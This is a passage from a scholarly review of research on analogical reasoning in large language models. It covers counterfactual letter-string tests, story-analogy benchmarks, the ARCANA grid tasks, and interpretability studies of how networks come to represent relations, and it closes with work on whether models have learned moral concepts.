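Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on puzzles the model had not been trained on. Some were letter strings like the ones Copycat works on. Others were grids of digits with a gap to fill, such as one with the rows 2 2 2, 5 5 5, and 6 6 followed by a blank.

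GPT-3 scored above the students' average on every type of digit puzzle, although the best student got them all right. It also did better overall on the letter strings and tended to do worse on the same types of these puzzles as the students. It even did well on puzzles that carry a pattern from letters to words. If *a b c* changes to *a b d*, for example, then *cold cool warm* should change to *cold cool hot*. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a broad ability to solve analogies without any direct training.

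Critics suspected that the model had simply seen a great deal of text like this. The alphabet in its usual order is everywhere on the internet, so a model could continue *i j k* correctly without any grasp of what it means for one letter to follow another. The critics therefore used counterfactual tasks, which alter the conventions of a familiar task so that memorised answers fail. Here is a letter-string problem with the usual alphabet and with a shuffled one:

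| | Usual alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the letters | a b c d e f g, and so on | begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends p d i c s e |
| Example | a b c d changes to a b c e | b f z t changes to b f z n |
| Question | i j k l | p d i c |
| Answer | i j k m | p d i s |

In both versions, the last letter changes to the next one in the given alphabet. In the shuffled alphabet, *s* follows *c*, so a solver who answers *p d i d* has reverted to the usual order.

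Hodel and West (2023) tested GPT-3 on shuffled alphabets and on puzzles with larger gaps between the letters. It did much worse than people on both, except on one type of change. Stevenson and colleagues gave a small set of letter puzzles to children, adults and several language models, and found that children carried the analogies over to unfamiliar symbols but the models did not. The children had read far less than any of the models, so a larger stock of examples does not explain their success.

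### Counting or analogy?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabet also tests counting. On their view, a solver has to work out that *t* is the ninth letter and *n* the tenth, and language models were known to count badly. They tested a version of GPT-4, a successor to GPT-3, that could write and run short programs. It used them to find the letters' positions and solved about as many puzzles as people did, while GPT-4 without this ability did significantly worse than people.

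The two versions of GPT-4 in that comparison differed in more than the ability to count. Webb and colleagues told plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with programs usually wrote out its reasoning, which may explain some of the improvement. Either explanation counts against the view that GPT-4 could only repeat familiar sequences, since nobody had published answers for this alphabet. But a result that depends on giving the model a tool, or letting it write out its reasoning, suggests that the ability was less general than the 2022 scores had implied.

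Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rejected the counting explanation. A solver can see that *n* comes after *t* without knowing that *t* is ninth. GPT-4 was always right when they asked it directly for the letter after a given one in a shuffled alphabet. It could evidently identify the relation that the puzzles required, but often failed to use it in solving them. This is a strong reply, but a puzzle requires several such look-ups at once, so a model that must answer immediately may get the single question right and still fail the puzzle.

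Their own experiment was larger than the earlier ones. They tested 263 people, recruited online, and three models on alphabets in which 2 to 20 letters had moved, and on invented alphabets of symbols. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over all the alphabets, including the usual one. A complication is a further difference between the example and the question, such as a reversed order or doubled letters.

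| Solver | No complication | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 36% | 32% | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 49% | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 27% | 22% | 20% |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse on the altered alphabets and worst on symbols. But when the puzzles had a single complication, people also scored substantially lower on symbols. On the hardest puzzles, both people and models did poorly with every alphabet.

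People also beat all three models on the simplest puzzles with the usual alphabet, which contradicts the original finding that GPT-3 outperformed people. GPT-3 scored about the same in Lewis and Mitchell's study as in Webb and colleagues', but Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better than the students in Los Angeles. So the original finding depended partly on which people were tested.

GPT-4 also did worse on the digit puzzles when Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position. Its accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. This is strange because moving the blank doesn't change the relations between the rows and columns, and GPT-4 could correctly say where the blank was in all nine grids used to check. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to people's accuracy or GPT-4's, though it looks like a bigger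 disruption. Perhaps a model trained to predict what comes next is much better at filling a gap at the end of a text than one in the middle. If so, some of GPT-4's success on the original puzzles came from their layout.

### Julius and the pears

Both groups also used 18 story problems from Gentner's research on people. In one, a mule called Julius finds some pears on a window sill. He suspects they are rotten and wants to get one to find out, but he can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver then chooses between two stories about a girl called Cindy in a record shop. In the first, Cindy suspects some records are bad, wants to buy them to find out, can't afford them and is disappointed. In the second, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides they are probably boring.

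The two Cindy stories have the same girl, the same shop and nearly the same events, but differ in what causes what. In the first, her low opinion of the records is her reason for wanting them, as it was for Julius. In the second, she consoles herself with that opinion after failing to get them, much like the fox with the grapes in Aesop. Moral judgment often depends on this kind of difference, because the same events can be a theft or a rescue depending on why someone acted.

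GPT-4 chose the right story in all 18 problems when that story came first, but in only 13 when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in either order. Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the right story often matched the original story sentence by sentence. When they rewrote the right story to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. There were too few stories to tell whether the rewriting lowered GPT-4's accuracy more than people's.

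GPT-4 was right slightly more often than people both before and after the rewriting, although these figures are usually cited as evidence against it. Its weakness was that the order of the options, an irrelevant detail, could change its answer. It could still have matched the stories reasonably well but tended to pick the first option when unsure, as some people do on questionnaires. A score from a single order can therefore overstate or understate what the model can do.

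### Stories with the same proverb

Eighteen stories are a poor basis for any conclusion, especially since some may have been in the models' training text. In *ARN*, Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) built a much larger benchmark, or standard set of test questions, from an existing collection of 2,500 short stories, each written to illustrate a given proverb. Two stories that illustrate the same proverb count as analogous. For each question, the solver reads one story and chooses which of two others is analogous to it.

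To separate near analogies from far ones, Sourati and colleagues had a language model list each story's characters, relationships, actions, goals and locations. A second program measured how similar these lists were in meaning. Two stories counted as near if they were alike in at least three of the five respects, and as far otherwise. The wrong options, or distractors, could also be near or far, which gave four kinds of question.

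The hardest questions pair a far analogy with a near distractor. One uses the proverb "hindsight is always twenty-twenty". In the source story, a new chief executive rashly goes after a small company, which turns out to be costing a fortune. In the analogous story, someone burned the turkey last year by putting too much oil in the fryer. In the distractor, another new chief executive decides to change the chip in a laptop, then realises that the whole laptop needs redesigning.

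The next table shows how often people and GPT-4 chose correctly. Guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the results for a program that picks the story with the more similar wording and subject.

| Right answer and distractor | People | GPT-4 | Similarity program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near analogy, far distractor | 99% | 94% | 84% |
| Near analogy, near distractor | 97% | 93% | 72% |
| Far analogy, far distractor | 97% | 57% | 13% |
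| Far analogy, near distractor | 91% | 29% | 1% |

The similarity program scored very low on far analogies partly because Sourati and colleagues had used it to find stories that shared a proverb but were otherwise as different as possible. GPT-4's score of 29% is more informative. The model did worse than guessing because it tended to choose the story that looked similar, so it would probably have paired the two chief executives. The human scores come from only two research assistants, who answered 120 questions, but on far analogies those scores were so far above GPT-4's that a larger sample would be unlikely to close the gap.

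The third-graders whom Narvaez and colleagues tested tended to match stories by their actions, and GPT-4 makes similar mistakes. Sourati and colleagues found that, of the five ways stories could be alike, shared actions misled GPT-4 the most. The similarity shows that this failure is not unique to machines, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 and the children used the same method, since actions take up most of the words in any short story and would mislead almost anyone who was matching on content.

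The benchmark relies on shared proverbs, which are only a rough sign that two stories share a system of relations. The turkey story has almost no plot to pair with the takeover, and a reader could reasonably find some hindsight in the laptop story too. Someone could also answer correctly by labelling each story with a proverb and comparing the labels. That would apply known categories without pairing the people and events in one story with those in the other. Most of the proverbs are practical advice, such as "there is no use crying over spilt milk", and a solver could recognise all these lessons without having the concept of theft or cruelty.

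### A retest in 2026

In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) removed the badly written stories from this set and tested newer models on the rest. They showed a model one story and 20 candidates, and asked it to score how parallel each candidate was to that story, from 0 to 10. A good model should give the highest scores to the candidates that share the story's proverb.

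They measured success by mean average precision. To calculate it for one story, go down the model's ranking and stop at each candidate that shares the proverb. At each stop, work out what fraction of the candidates so far share it, then average those fractions. If three candidates share the proverb, two possible rankings would score as follows:

- in first, second and sixth place: (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/6) ÷ 3 = 0.83
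- in second, seventh and twelfth place: (1/2 + 2/7 + 3/12) ÷ 3 = 0.35

The mean of these scores over all the stories is the mean average precision, and a perfect model would score 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.82. Two small Llama models, with about 1 billion and 8 billion weights, both scored about 0.35, and a probe of the smallest Llama model's internal activity did no better.

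McGovern and colleagues report no human score, so we can't tell from the 0.82 whether the models are as good as people. People averaged 96% on the original benchmark, but they were choosing between two stories, which is a different and probably easier task than ranking 20. McGovern and colleagues also don't say how many of the 20 candidates shared the proverb, which determines what a random ranking would score.

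Another of their measures, which is easier to interpret, is how often a model ranks a candidate that shares the proverb above one that does not. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%, while the two small Llama models scored 49% and 45%, no better than chance. This measure is fairly close to the two-way choice in the original benchmark, in which GPT-4 averaged 68% over the four kinds of question. Large models have therefore probably improved a good deal at recognising what a story is about.

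The newer models may not have improved as much on far analogies as on near ones. The candidates that shared a proverb included both near and far analogies, and the published scores do not separate them. Nobody has reported what proportion were far. Assuming that half were, and that the models made no mistakes on the near ones, they would have ranked the far ones correctly about 78% of the time, well above GPT-4's results but below the two research assistants'. The stories had also been public for several years, so the newer models may have been trained on some of them.

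### Melting ice on a grid

*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, October 2026) presents a benchmark designed to test far analogies directly. Its 200 tasks are in the style of ARC-AGI, a well-known series of puzzles about coloured grids. The solver sees three to five pairs of grids, before and after some change, and has to produce the "after" grid for a new case. In ARCANA the change imitates something in the real world, such as a candle burning down or rings dropping onto a pole.

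In one task, teal squares stand for ice, red for hot water and blue for cold water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and both then become cold water, with the total number of squares unchanged. A solver who sees the grids as melting ice can work out the rest from what they know about ice. Unlike most of the earlier tests, this one requires solvers to think of the source case themselves, which people in laboratory studies find the hardest step.

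Eighty undergraduates at Chinese universities gave 1,659 answers. Each task went to at least six students. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. People had one attempt at each task, and the models had 12, under four different sets of instructions.

| Solver | Average attempt, exact | Average attempt, small slips allowed | Solved in at least one of 12 attempts, exact |
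|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 69% | one attempt only |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 19% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 13% | 29% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 2% | 7% |

People's success rate per attempt was more than three times the best model's, though Chen and colleagues lead with the last column, where GPT-5.2 seems only about ten points behind people. For 93.5% of the tasks, at least two people found the solution, so very few were impossible. GPT-5.2 could solve many tasks occasionally but not reliably, whereas a person who had understood a task would be unlikely to get it wrong four times out of five.

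### Does drawing the grid get in the way?

A solver can see that a puzzle is about melting ice but still fail the exact test by colouring one square wrongly. Allowing small slips raised people's average by about 11 points and GPT-5.2's by only 2, so such slips explain little of the gap between them. One author decided what counted as a slip for both people and models, and nobody checked those decisions independently.

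Careless slips are only part of the problem. People worked on a screen with a button that copied the starting grid into the answer, and they could take up to 120 hours. The models had to write out the whole grid as numbers, and sometimes stopped before finishing, which counted as a failure. After finding the right analogy, a solver must also carry out the change correctly, perhaps over several steps. Physical intuition helps people do this, but a model may have to reason through each square.

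Chen and colleagues asked participants what each puzzle reminded them of, to measure how strongly finding the analogy was associated with solving the task. For people, the association was moderate, at 0.39 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). An appendix appears to report that GPT-5.2 found a suitable analogy on 159 of the 200 tasks, far more than it solved. If that is right, the model often found a good analogy but then failed to work out or draw the answer.

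In other tasks, the obstacle seems to have been finding the analogy. In a small group of puzzles based on pulleys, Gemini 3 Pro always named a correct analogy and solved 67%, while GPT-5.2 never named one and solved none. Gemini also overused some explanations, mentioning gravity in 59 of the 200 tasks, compared with 7 for people. A solver can also succeed without an analogy. One puzzle represents Kepler's law that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, but a solver could get it right just by noticing that the number of purple squares stays the same.

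The results for Claude Opus 4.5 are the best reason to doubt that ARCANA mainly measures analogy. Claude did as well as GPT-5.2 at ranking stories but solved only a tenth as many grids per attempt. If both tests measured one general ability to see shared relations despite surface differences, the two models should have scored similarly on both. Chen and colleagues left each model on its default reasoning setting, and Claude produced less than a third as much text per task as GPT-5.2. That may explain some of the difference, although Grok produced more than four times as much text as GPT-5.2 and still solved fewer tasks.

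Chen and colleagues also built a system that does part of the work for the models. Using an idea from Copycat, it has Gemini generate several real-world interpretations of a puzzle and vary them. GPT-5.2 then writes a program for each one, and the system runs the programs on the examples and sends back any errors for correction. It solved 9 of 17 tasks chosen mainly because the models had rarely or never solved them alone, so some of the failures in the table were not fixed limits of those models. But because the system helps with finding the analogy, drawing the grid and checking the answer all at once, its success doesn't show which of these had been the problem.

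### Old failures and newer models

Large models from late 2025 did much better at comparing stories, the older failure that has been retested most clearly. They can usually tell which of two stories shares a lesson with a third. They are much less reliable when they have to find a source case themselves and work out exactly what follows from it, as ARCANA requires. Both findings concern models nearly a year old by October 2026, and newer ones may do better.

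The studies that found failures with shuffled alphabets, moved blanks and the order of answers went no further than GPT-4. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason at length before answering, because they wanted to know what a model could do with a simple question and no help. That was a sensible test of the claim made for GPT-3, but it is a poor guide to models that now routinely reason at length. GPT-4's success with programs suggests that these newer models would solve many of the puzzles easily. This still needs testing, since a model can improve at shuffled alphabets and still be swayed by which story comes first.

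Most of these experiments also set an easier task than everyday analogy, because both cases are supplied and the model only has to match them. There is some evidence that models benefit from recalling a case of their own. McGovern and colleagues cite work by Yasunaga and colleagues in which models first produced a relevant example and then solved the problem. This worked better than asking them to reason step by step, especially with larger models such as GPT-4. Recall may be easier for a model that has read millions of examples than for people, but the model may also recall a solution to the same problem it was given.

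There is less evidence about whether a model can learn a pattern from analogies and keep it. Sourati and colleagues tested in-context learning by putting a few solved questions in the prompt before a new one. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both released before 2024, improved by nearly ten points on far analogies but became much worse at near ones. A solver who had learned to look for the lesson of a story should have improved at both, or at least not become worse at either. These models may instead have learned to tend to reject stories that looked alike. That habit still relies on surface similarity, and it would not help a child recognise theft.

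## How do neural networks come to represent relations?

A language model can complete "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to" without drawing an analogy. Its training text mentions *1984* and George Orwell together so often that it might answer "George Orwell" without the first half of the sentence. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) guarded against this by removing all or part of the first pair and discarding any question that a model could still answer. But there may always be another shortcut that the researchers didn't think of, so to find out whether a network uses the relation, they have to examine how it computes its answer.

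### Looking inside a network

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and changes that vector in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that copy information from one token's vector to another's. A head compares vectors to determine where to copy from. Meta's Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 heads.

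A probe can detect that a network's activity contains information about a relation, but the network may not use that information. Patching gives stronger evidence. Researchers run the network on two prompts, copy some of the activity from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes as their theory predicts. They can also switch a component off. If the network then fails, it probably needed that component, at least for that task.

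### Roles for arbitrary words

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues used these methods on puzzles built from random tokens. One puzzle is *iac ilege iac*, then *ptest yi ptest*, then *ks ixe* and a blank. The pattern is A-B-A, so the answer is *ks*. In other puzzles the pattern is A-B-B, so the last token repeats the second. Associations between tokens don't help, because the tokens are random and none appears in more than one example. Llama-3.1 70B solved 95% of these puzzles. The task is easy for people, and the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues used similar patterns in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old babies.

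Yang and colleagues found evidence that the model solves the puzzle in three steps, each with its own set of attention heads.

1. Turn words into roles. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third word of each example with the two before it. In *iac ilege iac*, it matches the first word. The heads pass on the position of the match and not much about the word itself, which gives the third word the role A. In an A-B-B example, it would match the second word and get the role B.
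2. Predict the next role. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" draw on the last word of each complete example. Both of these words have the role A, so the heads predict A again.
3. Turn the role back into a word. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word with the role A in the unfinished example, which is *ks*.

To test the first two steps, Yang and colleagues paired each prompt with a second one that used the same words in a different order.

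| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First example | iac ilege iac | ilege iac iac |
| Second example | ptest yi ptest | yi ptest ptest |
| Unfinished example | ks ixe | ixe ks |
| Pattern | A-B-A | A-B-B |
| Answer | ks | ks |

The complete examples end in the same words in both prompts, and both prompts have the same answer. Only the roles differ. If the heads carried the words themselves, copying their activity from the second run into the first should make no difference. If they carry roles, the first run now has B where it had A. In *ks ixe* the word with the role B is *ixe*, so the model should shift towards *ixe*, although that is the right answer to neither prompt. It did shift that way. Yang and colleagues measured the effect as

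s = (score for ixe − score for ks, after patching) − (score for ixe − score for ks, before patching)

where the scores are the numbers from which the model calculates the probability of each word. If the model favoured *ks* by 4 points before and by 1 point after, s would be 3. A positive s therefore shows a change in preference, which may be too small to change the answer.

When Yang and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. They had to switch off nearly all the low-scoring heads in the same layers to reduce it as much.

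The mechanism occurs in multiple models and kinds of puzzle. In a longer version of the paper, Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families and added letter-string and verbal analogies. They found similar steps in every family except GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, which did badly at the puzzles and rarely had symbol abstraction heads. A model may use different heads for different tasks, rather than one part for all analogies.

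The roles are also not perfectly abstract, because the heads in the first two steps keep some trace of the particular words. Yang and colleagues think this may explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

Other researchers have found circuits, or groups of heads that work together, that handle ordinary sentences. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes one that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads detect that *John* appears twice and others suppress that name, which leaves *Mary*. The circuit can therefore produce the right answer by using the repeated name, without having to represent what giving means.

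People had to write out the relations for the Structure-Mapping Engine, but Llama developed its roles in training without anyone specifying them. This partly answers the objection that people do the hard part for analogy programs. But the only relation in the A-B-A puzzle is sameness, which is about the easiest relation for an attention head to detect, because attention heads already work by comparing vectors. A network would have to represent *takes without permission* in some other way, because that relation is not a resemblance between two words.

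### Training networks from scratch

Llama's roles might come from the transformer's design or from its training text. The two are hard to separate in a finished model. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) therefore trained small networks from scratch on a shorter version of the puzzle, with one complete example and one unfinished one. Most of the networks had the same design as the smallest GPT-2.

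They measured whether a network had learned roles by its flip rate. Suppose the prompt is *iac ilege iac ks ixe*, so the right answer is *ks*. Li and Webb first recorded the network's activity at the third word for 1,000 A-B-A prompts and 1,000 A-B-B prompts, and averaged each set. Both sets used the same words, so the averages differed only because of the rule. At the third word of the new prompt, in every layer, they then made this change:

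new activity = old activity − A-B-A average + A-B-B average

The words of the prompt do not change. If the network now outputs *ixe*, as the A-B-B rule requires, the prompt counts as flipped. The flip rate is the share of test prompts that flip. A high flip rate means that the network represents the rule in a form that hardly depends on particular words, and that this representation controls the output.

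| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with less varied data | Flip rate with more varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different words | 0% with 50, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of words that always kept one role | Near 0% when all did | 98% when none did |
| Number of training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |

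With only 200 examples, the networks memorised the answers and failed on new prompts. Networks trained with fixed roles did well on ordinary tests, but they could do so without using the relations between the words in a prompt. Suppose that in training *iac* is always an A word and *ilege* always a B word. A network can then repeat the first word of the unfinished example if the third word is an A word, and the second if it is a B word. This method fails if the roles are reversed, and networks trained in this way on 100 words did fail when Li and Webb reversed them. A child who had only heard of boys taking toys from girls could make a similar mistake about theft. Networks trained with a much larger vocabulary passed, presumably because a general rule is easier to learn than thousands of separate associations.

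The table makes the effect of variety look somewhat clearer than it was. Li and Webb took the vocabulary figures when each network first reached 95% accuracy. When they kept training the networks that had vocabularies of 50 or 100 words far beyond that point, the flip rate eventually rose sharply, so a lack of variety only delayed the change to roles. The rise from 5% to 95% with ten rules may also be partly due to longer patterns, because those rules applied to patterns of five words instead of three.

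Next, Li and Webb kept the vocabulary at 10,000 words and removed, one at a time, features of the transformer that seem useful for handling roles, such as the direct comparison of vectors. The flip rate stayed at 100% in two of the three altered designs and averaged about 90% in the third. They also trained a multilayer perceptron, a simpler kind of network with no attention heads. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach full accuracy. How the perceptron represents the roles is still unknown.

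Changing the data could thus move the flip rate from 0% to nearly 100%, while changing the design hardly affected it. Li and Webb conclude that varied data, not design, is the main cause. GPT-2's failure fits this conclusion, since the same design developed symbol abstraction heads when its training data required them. But one of their results complicates it. With a vocabulary of 50, a two-layer network had a flip rate of 96% when it first became accurate, compared with 0% for the standard twelve-layer network. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the shortcut. If so, network size matters a good deal when the data are poor.

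The conclusion is also much safer for this puzzle than for language models. Each network trained only on one kind of puzzle in a fixed format, with millions of training prompts in most experiments. Even then, it developed only the first of the three kinds of head that Yang and colleagues found, and it applied the rule by a different method. The first step does seem easy to reproduce. In *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025), a two-layer model also learned abstract patterns of this sort.

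Li and Webb found a similar effect of variety in a second task, in which the network is given *Alice friendly Bob tall Bob* and should answer *tall*. The flip rate fell from 100% to 44% when each word could only be a name or only a description. In English, *Alice* is nearly always a name and *tall* nearly always a description. Ordinary text is therefore varied in some ways and predictable in others, and these experiments can't show how the two together affect a network over a whole pretraining run.

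### Matching two domains

Gentner's theory concerns whole systems of relations, such as those that the solar system shares with the atom. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) built an artificial version of such a comparison from two invented domains, usually with ten entities each. They gave every pair of entities in a domain a relation, and each entity had a counterpart in the other domain with the same relations. The network learned these relations and most of the pairings between counterparts, which were marked with a special symbol. It then had to supply a pairing that they had left out of its training.

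The networks probably did not succeed by elimination, although a solver who knew nine pairings out of ten could find the last that way. They failed when there were only 100 kinds of relation, where elimination would still have worked. The networks first memorised the facts, then learned to chain them together, as in concluding that Alice is Carol's grandmother because Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father. Only later could most of them complete an analogy by supplying the missing counterpart.

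By then, the entities of the two domains had taken up matching arrangements in the network's vectors. Here is a made-up example with two numbers per vector, where the real ones had 128:

| Solar system | Atom |
|---|---|
| Sun (1, 3) | Nucleus (5, 3) |
| Planet (2, 1) | Electron (6, 1) |

Adding (4, 0) to the coordinates of the sun gives those of the nucleus. Because both domains have the same shape, adding (4, 0) to the coordinates of the planet gives those of the electron, even if the network has never seen those two paired. The network appears to do much the same by adding the vector for the correspondence symbol.

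Minegishi and colleagues tracked the alignment by adding up the squared distances between counterparts, which in this example comes to 16 + 16 = 32. This total fell substantially before the networks became good at the missing pairings. But adding the symbol's vector to an entity gives its counterpart whenever the shapes match, however far apart they are. A separate measure of how closely the step from an entity to its counterpart agreed with the symbol's vector rose along with accuracy.

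This ability was fragile. With 1,000 kinds of relation, the networks learned the analogy and then gradually lost it as training continued. The ability also weakened when Minegishi and colleagues removed many of the facts or made the correspondence between the domains imperfect. Wider networks were not reliably better, and deeper ones needed a different training setting. Variety in the data mattered here too, but the claim that architecture hardly matters looks too simple for analogies of this kind.

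Language models develop a similar alignment within a single prompt, from one layer to the next. A small version of Google's Gemma 2 gave the right counterpart a probability of 74% in one analogy puzzle. When Minegishi and colleagues removed the markers around each entity, the probability fell to 9%. The relations had not changed, so the model's success depended on notation that should be irrelevant.

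The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for roles because it consists mostly of correlations. Minegishi and colleagues say that stronger interventions, such as patching, remain to be done. Their task also makes analogy easier for the network. The symbol marks when to draw an analogy, although some networks did so without one, at lower accuracy. Each relation also has the same label in both domains, as the Structure-Mapping Engine normally requires, so the network does not have to learn that losing credit is like losing a truck.

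### Finding a relation and applying it

A model that represents a relation may still fail to use it. Lee and colleagues studied this in three models with 7 to 14 billion weights each, using questions like the one about Jane Austen. For each model, they left out any question that relied on a fact the model could not give when asked directly, such as who wrote *1984*.

They also translated some of the models' internal activity into words by inserting it into another prompt that asked for a description. Facts about Jane Austen and *1984* appeared about as often before wrong answers as before correct ones, but the relation *author of* appeared much less often before wrong answers. So when the model failed, it usually had the facts but often had not represented the relation between them.

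Lee and colleagues tried to correct the wrong answers in two stages. First they replaced the opening pair with one that had led to a correct answer elsewhere, such as another book and its author. If the model still failed, they took its activity at the second name, where information about the relation tends to collect, and copied it to the word *as*, which links the two halves of the question. The table gives the share of all wrong answers that each stage corrected.

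| Model | Better opening pair | Then copying activity to "as" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3% | 17.5% | 50.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.4% | 23.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6% | 19.7% | 44.7% |

The first repair suggests that the model had not extracted the relation properly from the original pair. The second suggests that it had extracted the relation but did not transfer it to the new case. Lee and colleagues conclude that applying a relation is often as much of a bottleneck as encoding it. They read earlier research as showing that people, by contrast, have most trouble finding the relation and can then apply it fairly easily.

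Their figures don't quite show that the two bottlenecks are equal. The first repair fixed 38.4% of the errors, and the second fixed up to 38.1% of those that remained. As a share of all errors, the second fixed little more than half as many as the first. Lee and colleagues also tried many combinations of layers and reported the best, which inflates the figure for the second repair. On the other hand, between 38% and 50% of the errors remained after both repairs, and some of those may well have been failures of application. It is safer to conclude only that both problems occur. This agrees with Lewis and Mitchell's finding that GPT-4 could name the next letter of a shuffled alphabet when asked, but often failed to use that knowledge in a puzzle.

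Lee and colleagues also gave models stories that shared few words. When a model chose the analogous story, its activity usually matched words in similar positions, such as *water* with *air* and *house* with *lungs*. When it wrongly chose the story that only sounded similar, that story often had the closer match. This looks rather like structure mapping, but nobody altered the matches to see whether the model's choice would change.

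### Learning to draw analogies and learning from them

None of these experiments used moral material. A network that can tell A-B-A from A-B-B may be unable to represent the roles in a theft, because those roles depend on several relations at once, some of which explain others. Researchers have to use moral cases to investigate whether language models contain anything that corresponds to moral concepts.

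The experiments are also about how a network learns to draw analogies, not how it might learn a new concept by drawing one. Llama developed the attention heads it uses for these puzzles during training. When it solves a puzzle, it assigns the roles A and B by in-context learning, which leaves its weights unchanged, so it retains nothing afterwards. Minegishi and colleagues did change their networks' weights, but by training them on the facts of both domains and most of the pairings between them. By contrast, a child who comes to understand taking credit for someone else's work by comparing it to stealing a toy learns from the comparison itself.

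Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that shared structure helps a network learn from less data. They could test this by teaching a network one domain thoroughly, then giving it only a few facts about a second domain with the same structure. Another network would get the same few facts after learning a domain with a different structure. If the first network inferred the rest of the second domain much better, it would have learned something by analogy, though only about invented symbols.

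## Have language models learned moral concepts?

Some researchers look for moral concepts in a language model by collecting its judgments of moral cases, and others by examining its internal activity while it makes those judgments.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early project that trained a language model, Delphi, directly on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments of everyday situations. On situations it had not seen, Delphi gave the correct judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, which had no such training. Delphi also responded to small changes in wording. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

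The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and Jiang and colleagues concede that its answers showed pervasive biases and inconsistencies. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics also objected to the method, because the project aimed at right and wrong but trained Delphi on what people happen to think. That objection is a little harsh, since Jiang and colleagues do describe Delphi as predicting people's judgments, and a child also starts from the opinions around her. A bigger problem is that the new situations used to test Delphi came from the same collection as the training ones. Among 1.7 million examples, many of the new situations probably closely resembled a training example, so surface similarity could have produced much of the score.

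Jiang and colleagues concluded from GPT-3's low score that people must teach models morality explicitly. That now looks doubtful. Zhu and Lazar (2026) observe in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that pretraining, followed by general training to follow instructions and please human raters, was enough for at least some kinds of moral reasoning. Researchers have since moved on to harder tests.

### Writing a moral analysis

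MoReBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests the reasoning a model gives as well as its verdict, whereas traditional benchmarks often test only outcomes (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, *MoReBench*, 2026). Professional philosophers wrote a rubric for each of its 1,000 moral dilemmas, listing points a good answer should make and mistakes it should avoid. A model writes an analysis of the dilemma, and a second language model judges whether the analysis satisfies each point in the rubric. Strong models scored only about 60% to 75%.

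An essay rarely includes everything its author could have said, so Zhu and Lazar instead had each model do the philosophers' task and write its own rubric for 100 of the dilemmas. The judge then checked how many of the philosophers' points each rubric included.

| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's rubric | Score for the model's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
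| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the considerations philosophers think are relevant. But the measure may be too easy to reveal much if a model with 8 billion weights can beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three large models beat the four small ones by an average of 15 points on the essays and 3 on the rubrics.

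Perhaps the small models know nearly as much as the large ones but are worse at putting it into an essay. Or perhaps a long list of general points about honesty, autonomy and long-term consequences would match much of any philosopher's rubric. Researchers could test the second explanation by comparing each model's rubric with the philosophers' rubric for a different dilemma. If a model's rubric for a hospital dilemma matched 70% of the philosophers' points about a plagiarised essay, a score of 81% on the dilemma it was written for would be unimpressive.

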